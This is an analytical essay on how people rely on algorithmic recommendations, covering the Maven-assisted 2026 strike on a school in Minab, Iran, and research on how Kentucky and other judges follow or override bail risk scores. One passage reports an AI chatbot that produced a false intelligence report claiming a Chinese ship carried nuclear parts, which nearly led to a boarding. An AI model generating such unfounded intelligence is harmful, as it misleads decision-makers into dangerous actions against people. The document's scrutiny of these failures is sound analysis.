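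In late February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault on Iran. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the IRGC's navy was high on Centcom's target list. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the operation, which left staff days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. Preparing a list of proposed targets used to take hours, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

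Analysts could not update every record in time. According to CNN's sources, cited by Aydogan in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (2026), analysts updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed ones largely unverified. That order is sensible if the main worry is that a missile launcher has moved, but a fixed site can also change use, as when a building becomes a school.

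Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, alongside other candidates, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed, based on what officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg.

### The human checks and the launch

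American targeting traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Maven sits between the incoming intelligence and the later reviews. The New Indian Express reported that the Minab site moved through these stages and that confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout.

Some of the checks that might have exposed the error were optional. Albergotti's sources said reviewers would have looked over the targets again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Reviewers who noticed an anomaly would commonly ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Centcom could also have ordered "target vetting", which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a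 campaign, but nobody has established whether Centcom carried it out.

Centcom's team for reducing civilian harm also did not review the Minab site. Such teams map the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. The Pentagon had built them up after a 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of them, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. The officials blamed the missed review on these cuts and on a decision to leave the team out of planning. The review had become routine but was not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether it would have raised doubts about the site.

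The missiles struck on a Saturday morning, during classes. Officials cited by Bloomberg described two Tomahawk cruise missiles hitting the building and its grounds, while Just Security says the compound was struck three times. Amnesty International, in *Those responsible for deadly and unlawful US strike on school* (2026), found that guided weapons had directly hit the school and 12 structures in the IRGC compound next door. That pattern makes a stray missile unlikely, so the weapons probably hit the locations on the target list.

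Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026), which identified victims by name and grouped them into families, records at least 157 killed and 95 wounded at the school and an adjacent pharmacy. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Amnesty reported 168 dead in March, including more than 100 children, but Straight Arrow News later attributed a count of 156 to it, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, a total of 182. The number 168 appears both as the total and as the number of children, which may explain some of the disagreement. In March, Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, objected in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* that only sources tied to the Iranian regime had confirmed any figure. Airwars' list of names has since weakened that objection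 considerably.

### Who or what was to blame

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed humans. They said that thousands of people gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists long before a war, and that some of them missed the school or failed to record it. They thought AI was unlikely to make this mistake, because software can compare images pixel by pixel and search far more public information than an analyst can. Software may be able to do this, but the military was already using software in its targeting procedure, and nobody reports that it flagged the school.

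The officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg six months later gave a wider explanation, an accumulation of smaller failures that included the stale record, the rush, the staff cuts and too much reliance on Maven. Some Centcom personnel expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. If they took the absence of a warning to mean that the record was sound, they were showing automation bias.

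Palantir replied that the quality of the data, and the job of spotting flaws in the intelligence, were not its responsibility. It also said that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people who know its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users often understand a tool differently from how its contract describes it. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that Maven had no adequate check of that kind before, which fits Palantir's defence but also means that some officers were relying on a safeguard that did not exist.

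CNN's sources put more of the blame on senior commanders. According to Straight Arrow News, three people told CNN that the targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date, and that commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of them said that the commanders acted out of "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the school strike. Their account is hard to reconcile with the high confidence that Bloomberg's officials described. Perhaps commanders saw warnings on so many records that they stopped taking them seriously, or assumed that the site was still a naval base. Neither account says what any particular commander read before approving the Minab site.

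In May, however, Cooper told Congress that the school was on "an active IRGC cruise missile base", which made the case "more complex than the average strike". Al-Monitor (2026) notes that archived pages of the school's website place it next to an IRGC compound, and that Iran's foreign ministry called Cooper's statements a fabrication. Even if Cooper is right about the base, he has not explained why anyone would aim at the school building. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence".

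Semafor's and Bloomberg's accounts are more compatible than they appear from their headlines. People introduced the error years before the war, and it remained because nobody following the later procedure had a good reason, or enough time, to look for it.

Nobody has yet established whether Maven itself gave the site its high priority or only displayed a ranking that staff had chosen. Albergotti's sources thought the compound had probably been on a list that the military compiled over decades, which would mean that no algorithm discovered it. The Arms Control Association refers to an AI-generated target list but also calls AI's role unclear. It is also unknown whether Claude processed any information about the site. In June, Amnesty International USA complained that it had no further information about AI's part in the decision, and noted that Anthropic's chief executive had said he did not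 know either.

The inquiry could settle some of this, but the Pentagon does not appear to have released its findings as of early December 2026. Everything known about them therefore comes from unnamed officials who chose what to disclose. Hegseth announced the investigation in March and put a general from outside Centcom in charge. Cooper said on 19 May that it was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). By September the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said it had been almost complete for several months.

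### What a longer review could have caught

Two entries in a target database might each describe a building as an IRGC naval facility, even though one of the buildings has since become a school. If the entries look the same, a reviewer who consults nothing else can't tell them apart, and so will reject outdated entries of this kind at the same rate as accurate ones. The reviewer's approval then only ratifies the entry, whether the review takes twenty seconds or a whole day.

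Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all rely on the same false entry. If a school is listed as a naval facility, the lawyer can correctly conclude that the law permits an attack on a naval facility, and the weapons specialist can choose a suitable missile for one, but the strike will still hit a school.

To catch the error, someone had to look outside the record. Comparing a recent image with an old one would have shown the wall and the playground, and Albergotti suggests that even an internet search could have prevented the strike. Such checks take time, but the burden is small compared with the harm an error can cause. At five minutes each, searches for 1,000 targets would take 83 hours of work, or a little over four hours for a team of 20. Spending an hour on each target would take the same team 50 hours. That is a heavy load when the whole schedule is only days long, though a larger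 staff could have managed it, and planners could have started with buildings in towns.

CNN's reporting makes Minab a less clear example of a reviewer misled by the record. If the record carried a warning that it was years out of date, the commander had a reason to send it back and a way to find out more, even though the warning wouldn't have identified the building as a school. More time would then have helped, if someone had used it to gather new evidence. Retired general Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

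### Changes at Central Command

Bloomberg reported on 22 September that Centcom had tightened its procedures after the strike. According to The Yeshiva World's account of that report, *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Centcom also added more public information about where civilians are and strengthened the rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

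These changes address the right weakness because they bring in evidence from outside the old record. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many errors they miss or how often they flag a sound target. If false alarms are common, officers may stop paying attention. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that the software flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It would raise 114 flags, and only 16 would mark real errors. A commander in a hurry might dismiss them all, as CNN's sources say commanders dismissed the warnings about old data.

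Maven still cannot correct the official intelligence databases. If an analyst catches a mistake in Maven and nobody corrects the source, the same entry can reappear in the next plan. Some defence officials and outside experts fear that outdated intelligence could lead to another deadly error. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg's report, says they privately rate the chances of a repeat as high.

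### A false report about a Chinese ship

During the same war, American forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that a chatbot had helped to write. Lillis and Cohen reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, a special operations analyst gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

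Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered how the analyst had produced it. Human review narrowly worked in this case because someone asked where the claim had come from. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that decision-makers are used to treating documents in this format as reliable, so the second use of AI had made the error harder to spot. CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. These accounts also do not explain what prompted the late scrutiny, so it is hard to say whether the procedure or one doubtful official caught the error.

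### Early use in Syria and Somalia

Maven had contributed to strikes long before the war with Iran. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, recounts a 2019 attack in the Syrian village of Barisha, during the American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said that they were farm labourers on their way home. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is accurate, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander had to judge whether the people in it were a threat, and the detection gave him little help with that.

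Shabibi also examined Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017 after training its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. He found that civilian harm rose afterward, and he found no evidence that the software reduced it. This counts against the hope of Maven's early backers that better information would protect civilians, but it is weak evidence that Maven caused the rise. The military keeps secret how many strikes Maven's algorithms assisted, so outsiders cannot compare those strikes with the rest. A change in the number of strikes or in the rules for approving them could also have increased the harm.

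## Bail recommendations that judges follow selectively

American judges who set bail often have only a few minutes for each defendant, about as long as targeting staff in Gaza or at Central Command may have had for some targets. But the judges reject recommendations far more often. Much of the best evidence comes from Kentucky, where one agency scores defendants statewide and where a law in June 2011 changed what judges heard along with the score.

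### What bail is, and how Kentucky scored a defendant

After an arrest, a judge decides the terms of the defendant's release before trial. The judge may release the person on a promise to return, or set money bail, a sum the defendant must post to get out of jail. The legal aim is the lowest bail that will bring the defendant back to court and protect the public. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. White could not pay the $7,500 bail the judge set, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. People can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and they are more likely to plead guilty while held there.

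Kentucky judges usually make the first bail decision by telephone. Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer employed by the courts calls a judge and describes the defendant and the alleged offence. The defendant is not on the call, and no prosecutor has reviewed the charges. The state bans commercial bail bonds, so a defendant who cannot afford bail cannot pay a company to post it.

From March 2011 to June 2013, the officer calculated a risk score from twelve yes-or-no questions. The agency had chosen the questions by fitting a statistical model to past Kentucky cases to find which facts predicted that a released defendant would miss court or be arrested again. The table applies the questions and points from *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) to an invented defendant. Police arrest her for shoplifting while an earlier case against her is open. She has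 a part-time job and has lived at the same address for years. She once missed a court date in a misdemeanour case and has had three misdemeanour convictions for drunkenness in the past five years.

| Question | Points | Her answer | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified local address, and in the area for the past year? | 2 if no | Yes | 0 |
| Verified means of support? | 1 if no | Yes | 0 |
| Current charge a class A, B or C felony? | 1 if yes | No | 0 |
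| New charge while another case is pending? | 7 if yes | Yes | 7 |
| Warrant for missing court, or an earlier missed date for a felony or misdemeanour? | 2 if yes | Yes | 2 |
| Earlier missed date for a criminal traffic offence? | 1 if yes | No | 0 |
| Prior misdemeanour convictions? | 2 if yes | Yes | 2 |
| Prior felony convictions? | 1 if yes | No | 0 |
| Prior convictions for violence? | 1 if yes | No | 0 |
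| History of drug or alcohol abuse? | 2 if yes | Yes | 2 |
| Prior conviction for felony escape? | 3 if yes | No | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony? | 1 if yes | No | 0 |
| **Total** | **24 at most** | | **13** |

A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to 24 high. The defendant scored 13. If she had lost her job and had no other support, she would have scored 14. Her drinking convictions counted twice, once as convictions and once as a history of alcohol abuse. The officer told the judge only the risk level, so the judge could not distinguish her from someone who scored 6.

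The levels rank defendants but don't show how likely any of them is to miss court or face a new charge, so "high risk" can sound worse than it is. According to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*, 79% of released defendants in the state appeared in court, as did 63% of those the tool rated most likely to miss it. In 2018, 76% of released defendants with a higher risk of reoffending faced no new charge before trial, compared with 89% of all released defendants. These figures are for a tool that Kentucky adopted later, and they exclude defendants who stayed in jail, who might have done worse.

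### The 2011 law and its fading effect

Kentucky's incarcerated population grew sharply between 2000 and 2010. The legislature responded with House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011. It required judges to consider a defendant's risk level, which officers could previously leave out when they called the judge. It recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge who disagreed with a recommendation had to give the officer a reason, but a couple of words, such as "flight risk", were enough.

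The legislature was asking judges for a large change. About 90% of defendants scored low or moderate, but judges had been releasing only 32% without money bail. A recommendation that matched existing practice would have covered scores below 4, but this one covered scores below 14. Although the points came from data, the cut-off was a policy choice, so a judge who rejected "release" was not necessarily disputing the estimate of risk.

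Megan Stevenson, a law professor, used records of more than a million criminal cases to study the law's effects. She reported in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges changed their bail-setting significantly, but that the share of defendants released from jail rose only a little. A change in bail-setting does not always change who is released, because some defendants would have paid their bail anyway. According to The Intercept (2020), releases without a bail payment rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, with a larger rise for people at low or moderate risk. Stevenson told the site that judges then "were going back to their prior ways," and more than half of the increase had disappeared by the start of 2016.

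Missed court dates and pretrial crime also went up. That could happen even if judges released the right people, since anyone who leaves jail can then miss court or commit an offence. But the increases are evidence against the hope that a risk score would let courts release more people without increasing either.

Researchers disagree about why the effect faded. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, attributes it to officials' waning support for the tool. The American Constitution Society's *ACS Releases Roadblock to Reform* (2018) summarises a report in which Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac blame politics, because Kentucky's system for selecting judges rewards looking tough on crime. But judges had the same incentive in the summer of 2011, when many of them changed their behaviour, so politics alone cannot explain why they changed back. Perhaps a few released defendants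 committed crimes that made the news, or court managers stopped paying attention. Kentucky also replaced the twelve questions with a different tool in July 2013, partway through the decline.

Stevenson compared bail before and after the law, so her results reflect everything the law changed. The bill ran to about 150 pages and also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. For bail itself, the law made the risk level compulsory and attached a recommendation to it on the same day, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot show which change influenced the judges.

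### Separating the recommendation from the prediction

Alex Albright, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, found a way to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the risk information behind it. Judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before recommendations were added in June 2011, and the formula for calculating it stayed the same from March 2011 until mid-2013. If recommendations affected decisions only by informing judges about risk, adding them should have made little difference.

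Albright analysed more than 130,000 first bail decisions from this period, excluding offences for which the law now required police to issue a citation. Albright used high-risk defendants as the comparison group because the law made no recommendation for them. If some other event in June 2011 had made judges more lenient, these defendants would have benefited too, but their treatment hardly changed. For low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%.

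That 50% is an upper limit on the effect of the recommendation, since some judges may not have heard the risk level until the law required it, and hearing it could explain part of the change. Albright therefore compared defendants whose scores were only a point apart, on either side of a cut-off. The table shows how much more often judges gave "lenient bail", meaning release with no money required, to defendants just below the cut-off.

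| Cut-off | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (13) and high (14) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low (5) and moderate (6) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Rates of lenient bail already differed across the upper cut-off before the law, because defendants with 14 points carried a worse label and more of them had felony convictions. After the law, there was also a recommendation on only one side of the cut-off. Subtracting the old gap from the new one gives an effect of 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the 16% of defendants with 14 points who got lenient bail.

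The lower cut-off shows how often judges used the levels before the law required it. The law gave the same recommendation on both sides of this cut-off, so the gap there reflects the label alone. Before the law, the gap was 80% as large as afterwards, which suggests that judges had been consulting the levels in about 80% of cases. In the other 20%, judges heard the label only after the law took effect, which may explain some of the 6.2 points. The label's full effect at the upper cut-off could be at most 8.1 points (6.5 divided by 0.8), so hearing it in an additional fifth of cases could explain at most 1.6 points. The recommendation therefore accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30% to 40%.

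These bounds are imprecise. The data from before the law cover less than three months, and the two-point change at the lower cut-off is not statistically significant, so the 80% is a rough estimate. McKay's article puts the increase for defendants just below the upper cut-off at 50%, but that figure comes from an earlier draft, and Albright has since lowered it.

A simpler check gives stronger evidence that being told to release people influenced judges, apart from any information about risk. Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who scored zero, with no earlier convictions, missed court dates or pending cases. Any judge could tell within seconds that such a person was low risk, so the label "low" added no information. Lenient bail for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

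Judges still rejected the recommendation in about half of the cases it covered. For defendants with a score of zero, adding the estimated effect to the earlier rate puts lenient bail at about 75%, so judges overrode the recommendation for about one in four. For those with 13 points, like the shoplifter, lenient bail rose only from 18% to about 28%, so judges overrode it for nearly three in four. The calls lasted only a few minutes, so a short review evidently does not force a reviewer to agree, at least where refusing takes two words and the reviewer has firm views. These rates do not show whether judges rejected the right cases.

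### A recommendation as cover

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge from blame. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can see it when a judge keeps someone in jail who would have caused no trouble. Kentucky elects its judges, so they can lose their jobs over visible mistakes. Albright told McKay that with a recommendation in place, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

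The paper sets this out as a comparison of two expected costs to the judge's reputation. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant released without money bail misses court or commits a new offence, and *m* the blame the judge would then face. Let *q* be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *k* the cost to the judge of having jailed someone. If a defendant pays the bail and then offends, the judge faces no blame, because being strict looks to have been correct. The judge therefore sets money bail when

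*p* × *m* > *q* × *k*

Suppose that *p* is 20%, *q* is 50%, and, in arbitrary units, *m* is 10 and *k* is 3. The judge's expected penalty is then 2 for release and 1.5 for money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation to release lowers the blame, *m*, from 10 to 7, the expected penalty for release falls to 1.4 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the judge's opinion of the defendant, *p*, has not changed.

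Automation bias requires trust in the tool, but a judge who wants cover may follow a tool they think is worthless because doing so deflects some of the blame. The 2025 version of Albright's paper gives examples from elsewhere. In New York City, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail killed people, and the district attorney faced calls for removal partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. The Milwaukee case shows that a score can also make leniency more dangerous for an official when it indicates high risk.

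Albright describes this evidence as anecdotal, and the statistics also do not settle whether judges used the recommendations as cover. They show that recommendations do more than convey risk, since judges responded even when they had nothing to learn from a recommendation. But a judge might also follow a recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or to avoid the minor effort of giving a reason for departing from it. Either motive, like the desire for cover, would make lenient bail more common for defendants with low and moderate scores without changing decisions for those with high scores. Researchers could try to separate these explanations by checking whether recommendations had more effect on judges who expected a serious challenger at the next election. Cover also does not explain why judges drifted back to money bail, unless the public had stopped accepting the recommendations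 as an excuse.

### Unequal departures for Black and white defendants

Kentucky's bail recommendation opened a racial gap, even though giving the same recommendation to everyone with the same score should make treatment more uniform. An earlier draft, Albright (2024), found that Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk received lenient bail at similar rates before the law. The recommendation then raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 for Black defendants. The difference appeared between people with identical scores, and only where the recommendation applied.

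Black defendants were 9.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. If judges had always followed the tool's recommendation, the gap would have been 3.3 points, so their departures account for about two-thirds of the actual gap. The tool would still have produced a gap because Black defendants had higher scores on average, 6.4 compared with 5.3. Their scores were higher largely because more of them had missed court dates or had felony or violent convictions.

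Most of the gap between white and Black defendants in how often judges followed the recommendation came from differences between judges. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation across their whole caseload. When Albright allowed the response to the law to vary by judge, the gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. This does not rule out discrimination by some judges, but there is little sign in the data that the same judge usually treated the two groups differently.

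Stevenson's finding that risk assessment had no effect on racial disparities is more consistent with this than it first appears. According to Albright, Stevenson found that judges who saw more white defendants became more lenient after the law, and that disparities did not change once she accounted for changes in each circuit court. A defendant in a county with many Black defendants was still worse off than one with the same score in a mostly white county, even if the local judge treated everyone alike.

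Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places may expect a recommendation to give them less political cover. This is a guess about motives, and other differences between counties could explain the pattern. The link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants is no longer statistically significant once the analysis controls for whether a county is rural, so city judges may resist the recommendation for reasons unrelated to race. The 2025 version of the paper omits the racial analysis.

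### Citing a score after the decision

Court records show what Kentucky's judges decided, but not how they thought about the scores. Between July 2022 and July 2023, the sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges about such scores in four large urban courts, one each in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West of the United States. They made up 44% of the judges assigned to pretrial hearings there. Esthappan also interviewed 46 pretrial officers, public defenders and prosecutors, and spent 50 hours watching hearings in the Midwestern court, which typically lasted about five minutes each.

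Esthappan found that judges cited risk scores when the scores helped them and otherwise set them aside. Many hearings opened with a statement that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges would say "despite" the score and then give a brief moral assessment of the case. Esthappan concludes that this selective use lent legitimacy to punitive decisions. Judges take a political risk when they release someone against a high score, but not when they detain someone against a low one.

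The interviews show more clearly that judges use scores selectively than that they do so to be harsher. A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Hall admitted to using scores as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". His example was a victim who wanted the defendant locked up, so the score helped him justify leniency. Judge Garcia departed from scores in both directions. She rejected a high score for a 62-year-old with a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine because the score rested on a long criminal history. In a hearing that Esthappan watched, she interrupted a public defender who was citing a low score, and she ordered detention because the defendant had carried a gun with an extended magazine. She had complained in her interview that the tool did not consider weapons, which is a real gap, so she may have had a sound reason to depart from the score.

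A score can serve as a justification after the fact because it will often match the decision of a judge who ignores it. Suppose a judge looks only at the charge and detains 40 of 100 defendants, while the tool rates 30 of the 100 as high risk for reasons unrelated to the charges. On average, 12 defendants will be both detained and rated high risk, and another 42 will be released with a lower rating. The judge can say that the assessment guided the decision in those 54 cases, and can say "despite the score" in the other 46. According to the transcript, the judge would consult the tool in every case and follow it in most, but removing the tool would not change any decisions.

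A different score would change the decision of a judge who defers to it, but only the stated reason of a judge who uses it to justify a decision already made. Deference leaves the judge with too little influence, whereas citing the score afterwards hides the full influence the judge kept. In the second case, a defence lawyer challenging the detention may spend the hearing disputing the tool when the judge's real objection was to the charge. Cover, as Albright describes it, falls between the two: the judge need not believe the score but still decides differently because of the recommendation.

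Some of the judges in Esthappan's study let the scores inform their decisions. Judge Brown said they were most useful when he had just run into court and had no time to read the file, which sounds as if he deferred to them when rushed. Judge Miller said that the tool was more accurate than a judge's gut and that judges should definitely follow it for defendants they were going to release anyway. That advice is odd because judges would be following the tool mainly when they already agreed with it.

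Interviews cannot establish how often scores change decisions. Judges may not know what influenced them, and an elected judge has reasons to sound independent or scientific, depending on the audience. Esthappan cites a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues (2019) in which 79% of judges said they always or often decided in line with a tool's recommendations. Judges in Kentucky followed their tool's recommendations only about half the time. The survey covered other places and tools, so both figures could be right, but the contrast is a reason not to treat self-reports as a measure of what judges do.

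Watching hearings has a similar limit, because an observer hears the reason a judge gives but cannot see what the judge would have done with a different score. Esthappan acknowledges that the study does not systematically measure effects on release, and suggests analysing court transcripts. Transcripts would show how often judges cite scores and in which direction, but they too record only stated reasons.

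Albright's lower cut-off gives better evidence of the cause because it allows a comparison of nearly identical defendants who received different scores. Defendants with five points were 9.9 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those with six, although the recommendation was the same for both. At least in Kentucky, then, the label changed some decisions and wasn't only used to justify decisions already made. Nobody has published the same comparison for Esthappan's four courts, where the tools and the local politics were different.

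## Whether judges' overrides improve on the score

Kentucky's judges rejected about half of the recommendations to release, but court records do not show whether those rejections were right. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 defendants, and a judge releases 80 and keeps the other 20 in jail. If 12 of the 80 miss court or face a new arrest, those are errors by both the tool and the judge, since both chose release. The 20 overrides cannot be checked this way, because nobody can observe what those defendants would have done if released. The records would look the same whether all 20 would have missed court or been arrested, which would make every override right, or none would have, which would mean the judge jailed 20 people needlessly.

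### How researchers get round the missing outcomes

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's own decisions determine which outcomes they can observe. A judge who jails people for threatening witnesses, for example, may be picking out defendants who are more dangerous than their scores suggest. If researchers assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, they are assuming that whatever else the judge knew was worthless, when that is what they are trying to find out.

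Some courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so each judge sees much the same mix of defendants. Researchers can then use the defendants a lenient judge releases to estimate how some of those a strict judge jails would have behaved. They can also run a randomised trial, in which the judge sees the score in some cases, chosen by lot, and not in others. The two groups of defendants are alike on average, so a difference in results too large to be chance must come from the judge seeing the score.

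### Sixty-two judges in one city

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used the first method in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city. They analysed 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's pretrial agency gave each defendant two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. It recommended detention whenever the new-arrest score was 6, which happened in about 16% of cases.

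The judges worked rotating shifts around the clock, so a defendant's judge depended largely on when the police made the arrest. Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. This narrow aim makes their decisions easier to evaluate than sentences, which can have several purposes.

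The judges overrode 18% of all recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants the tool recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

A judge may override a tool because they want to release more or fewer defendants than it recommends, or because they think it ranks the defendants wrongly. Only the second kind of disagreement tests the judge's skill at predicting misconduct, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who followed the tool's ranking and changed only the cut-off would match the tool exactly.

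To make that estimate, the researchers took everyone with a score at or below a given cut-off. They plotted each judge's release rate for this group against the share of released defendants who committed misconduct, and fitted a line through the 62 points. Many judges released a large majority of the group, so the researchers had to extend the line only modestly to reach a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes would be missing. They repeated this for a range of cut-offs. The method depends on random assignment, without which they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the tool.

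The paper estimates that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. Misconduct among released defendants was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool at the same release rates, a difference of about 300 offences a year. The paper also estimates that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

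The comparison with random release is less certain than the comparison with the tool. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 97%. The averages behind it also look odd. Released defendants had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, and the researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, the remaining 17% would have had a rate of only about 9%, even though people with the highest scores were far more likely to be in jail. Perhaps the judges did jail safer people than they released. But the standard error of one point on the 14.7% becomes about six points on the 9%, so the jailed defendants may well have been at least as risky as those released.

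The finding that most judges did worse than the tool was less sensitive to the researchers' assumptions. In one check, they extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge, then assumed the best and worst about everyone else. At least 87% of judges still did worse. The figure was 91% when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so it is unlikely that the judges were just concentrating on the most serious crimes. The version Angelova and colleagues later published in the *Review of Economic Studies* keeps the 90% result.

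A bigger worry is that the study counts defendants given money bail as released if they paid and as detained if they could not. Of the released defendants, 37% had money bail set at their first hearing. In such cases, whether the judge's decision counted as an override depended partly on the defendant's savings. Judges may therefore look worse at predicting misconduct than they were, because they did not choose exactly who stayed in jail. But it is fair to hold judges responsible for setting bail without knowing whether the defendant could pay it.

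### What set the better judges apart

The researchers divided the judges into two groups, placing a judge in the better one if the estimated probability that the judge did worse than the tool was below 90%. This definition is generous, since a judge with an 85% chance of being worse would qualify. Even so, misconduct was 1.5 points lower under the better group than under the tool, and 3.5 points higher under the rest. Among the 54 judges with enough cases to split into an earlier and a later half, those who did well in the first half tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after an adjustment for statistical noise.

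The better judges did not override the score less often than the others, and they did not differ noticeably in experience, sex, race or party. Of the eight characteristics the researchers tested, only a past career in law enforcement predicted performance. Judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, though one such result among eight could be due to chance.

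Both groups treated the facts in the score, such as prior arrests, in much the same way, but they differed in how they used facts that the tool left out. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or an address in another state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, or people about whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, although both facts predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the weaker ones put more weight on race, and the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and money.

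The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. After they handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, shows the weaker judges' rate reaching its lowest point two shifts after the case. The rate recovered soon afterwards, which suggests alarm more than a lasting change of mind about risk.

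Some of the better judges' advantage may have come from the release conditions they set rather than from prediction. For defendants at the same level of risk, they set money bail about 10 percentage points less often than the weaker judges, and more often ordered supervision or conditions about drugs and alcohol. If those conditions keep people out of trouble, a judge can do better than the tool by helping defendants whom both would have released. The comparison cannot separate this effect from skill at choosing whom to release.

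### The randomised trial in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court. The county used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A local formula then turned the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", which means release without a deposit.

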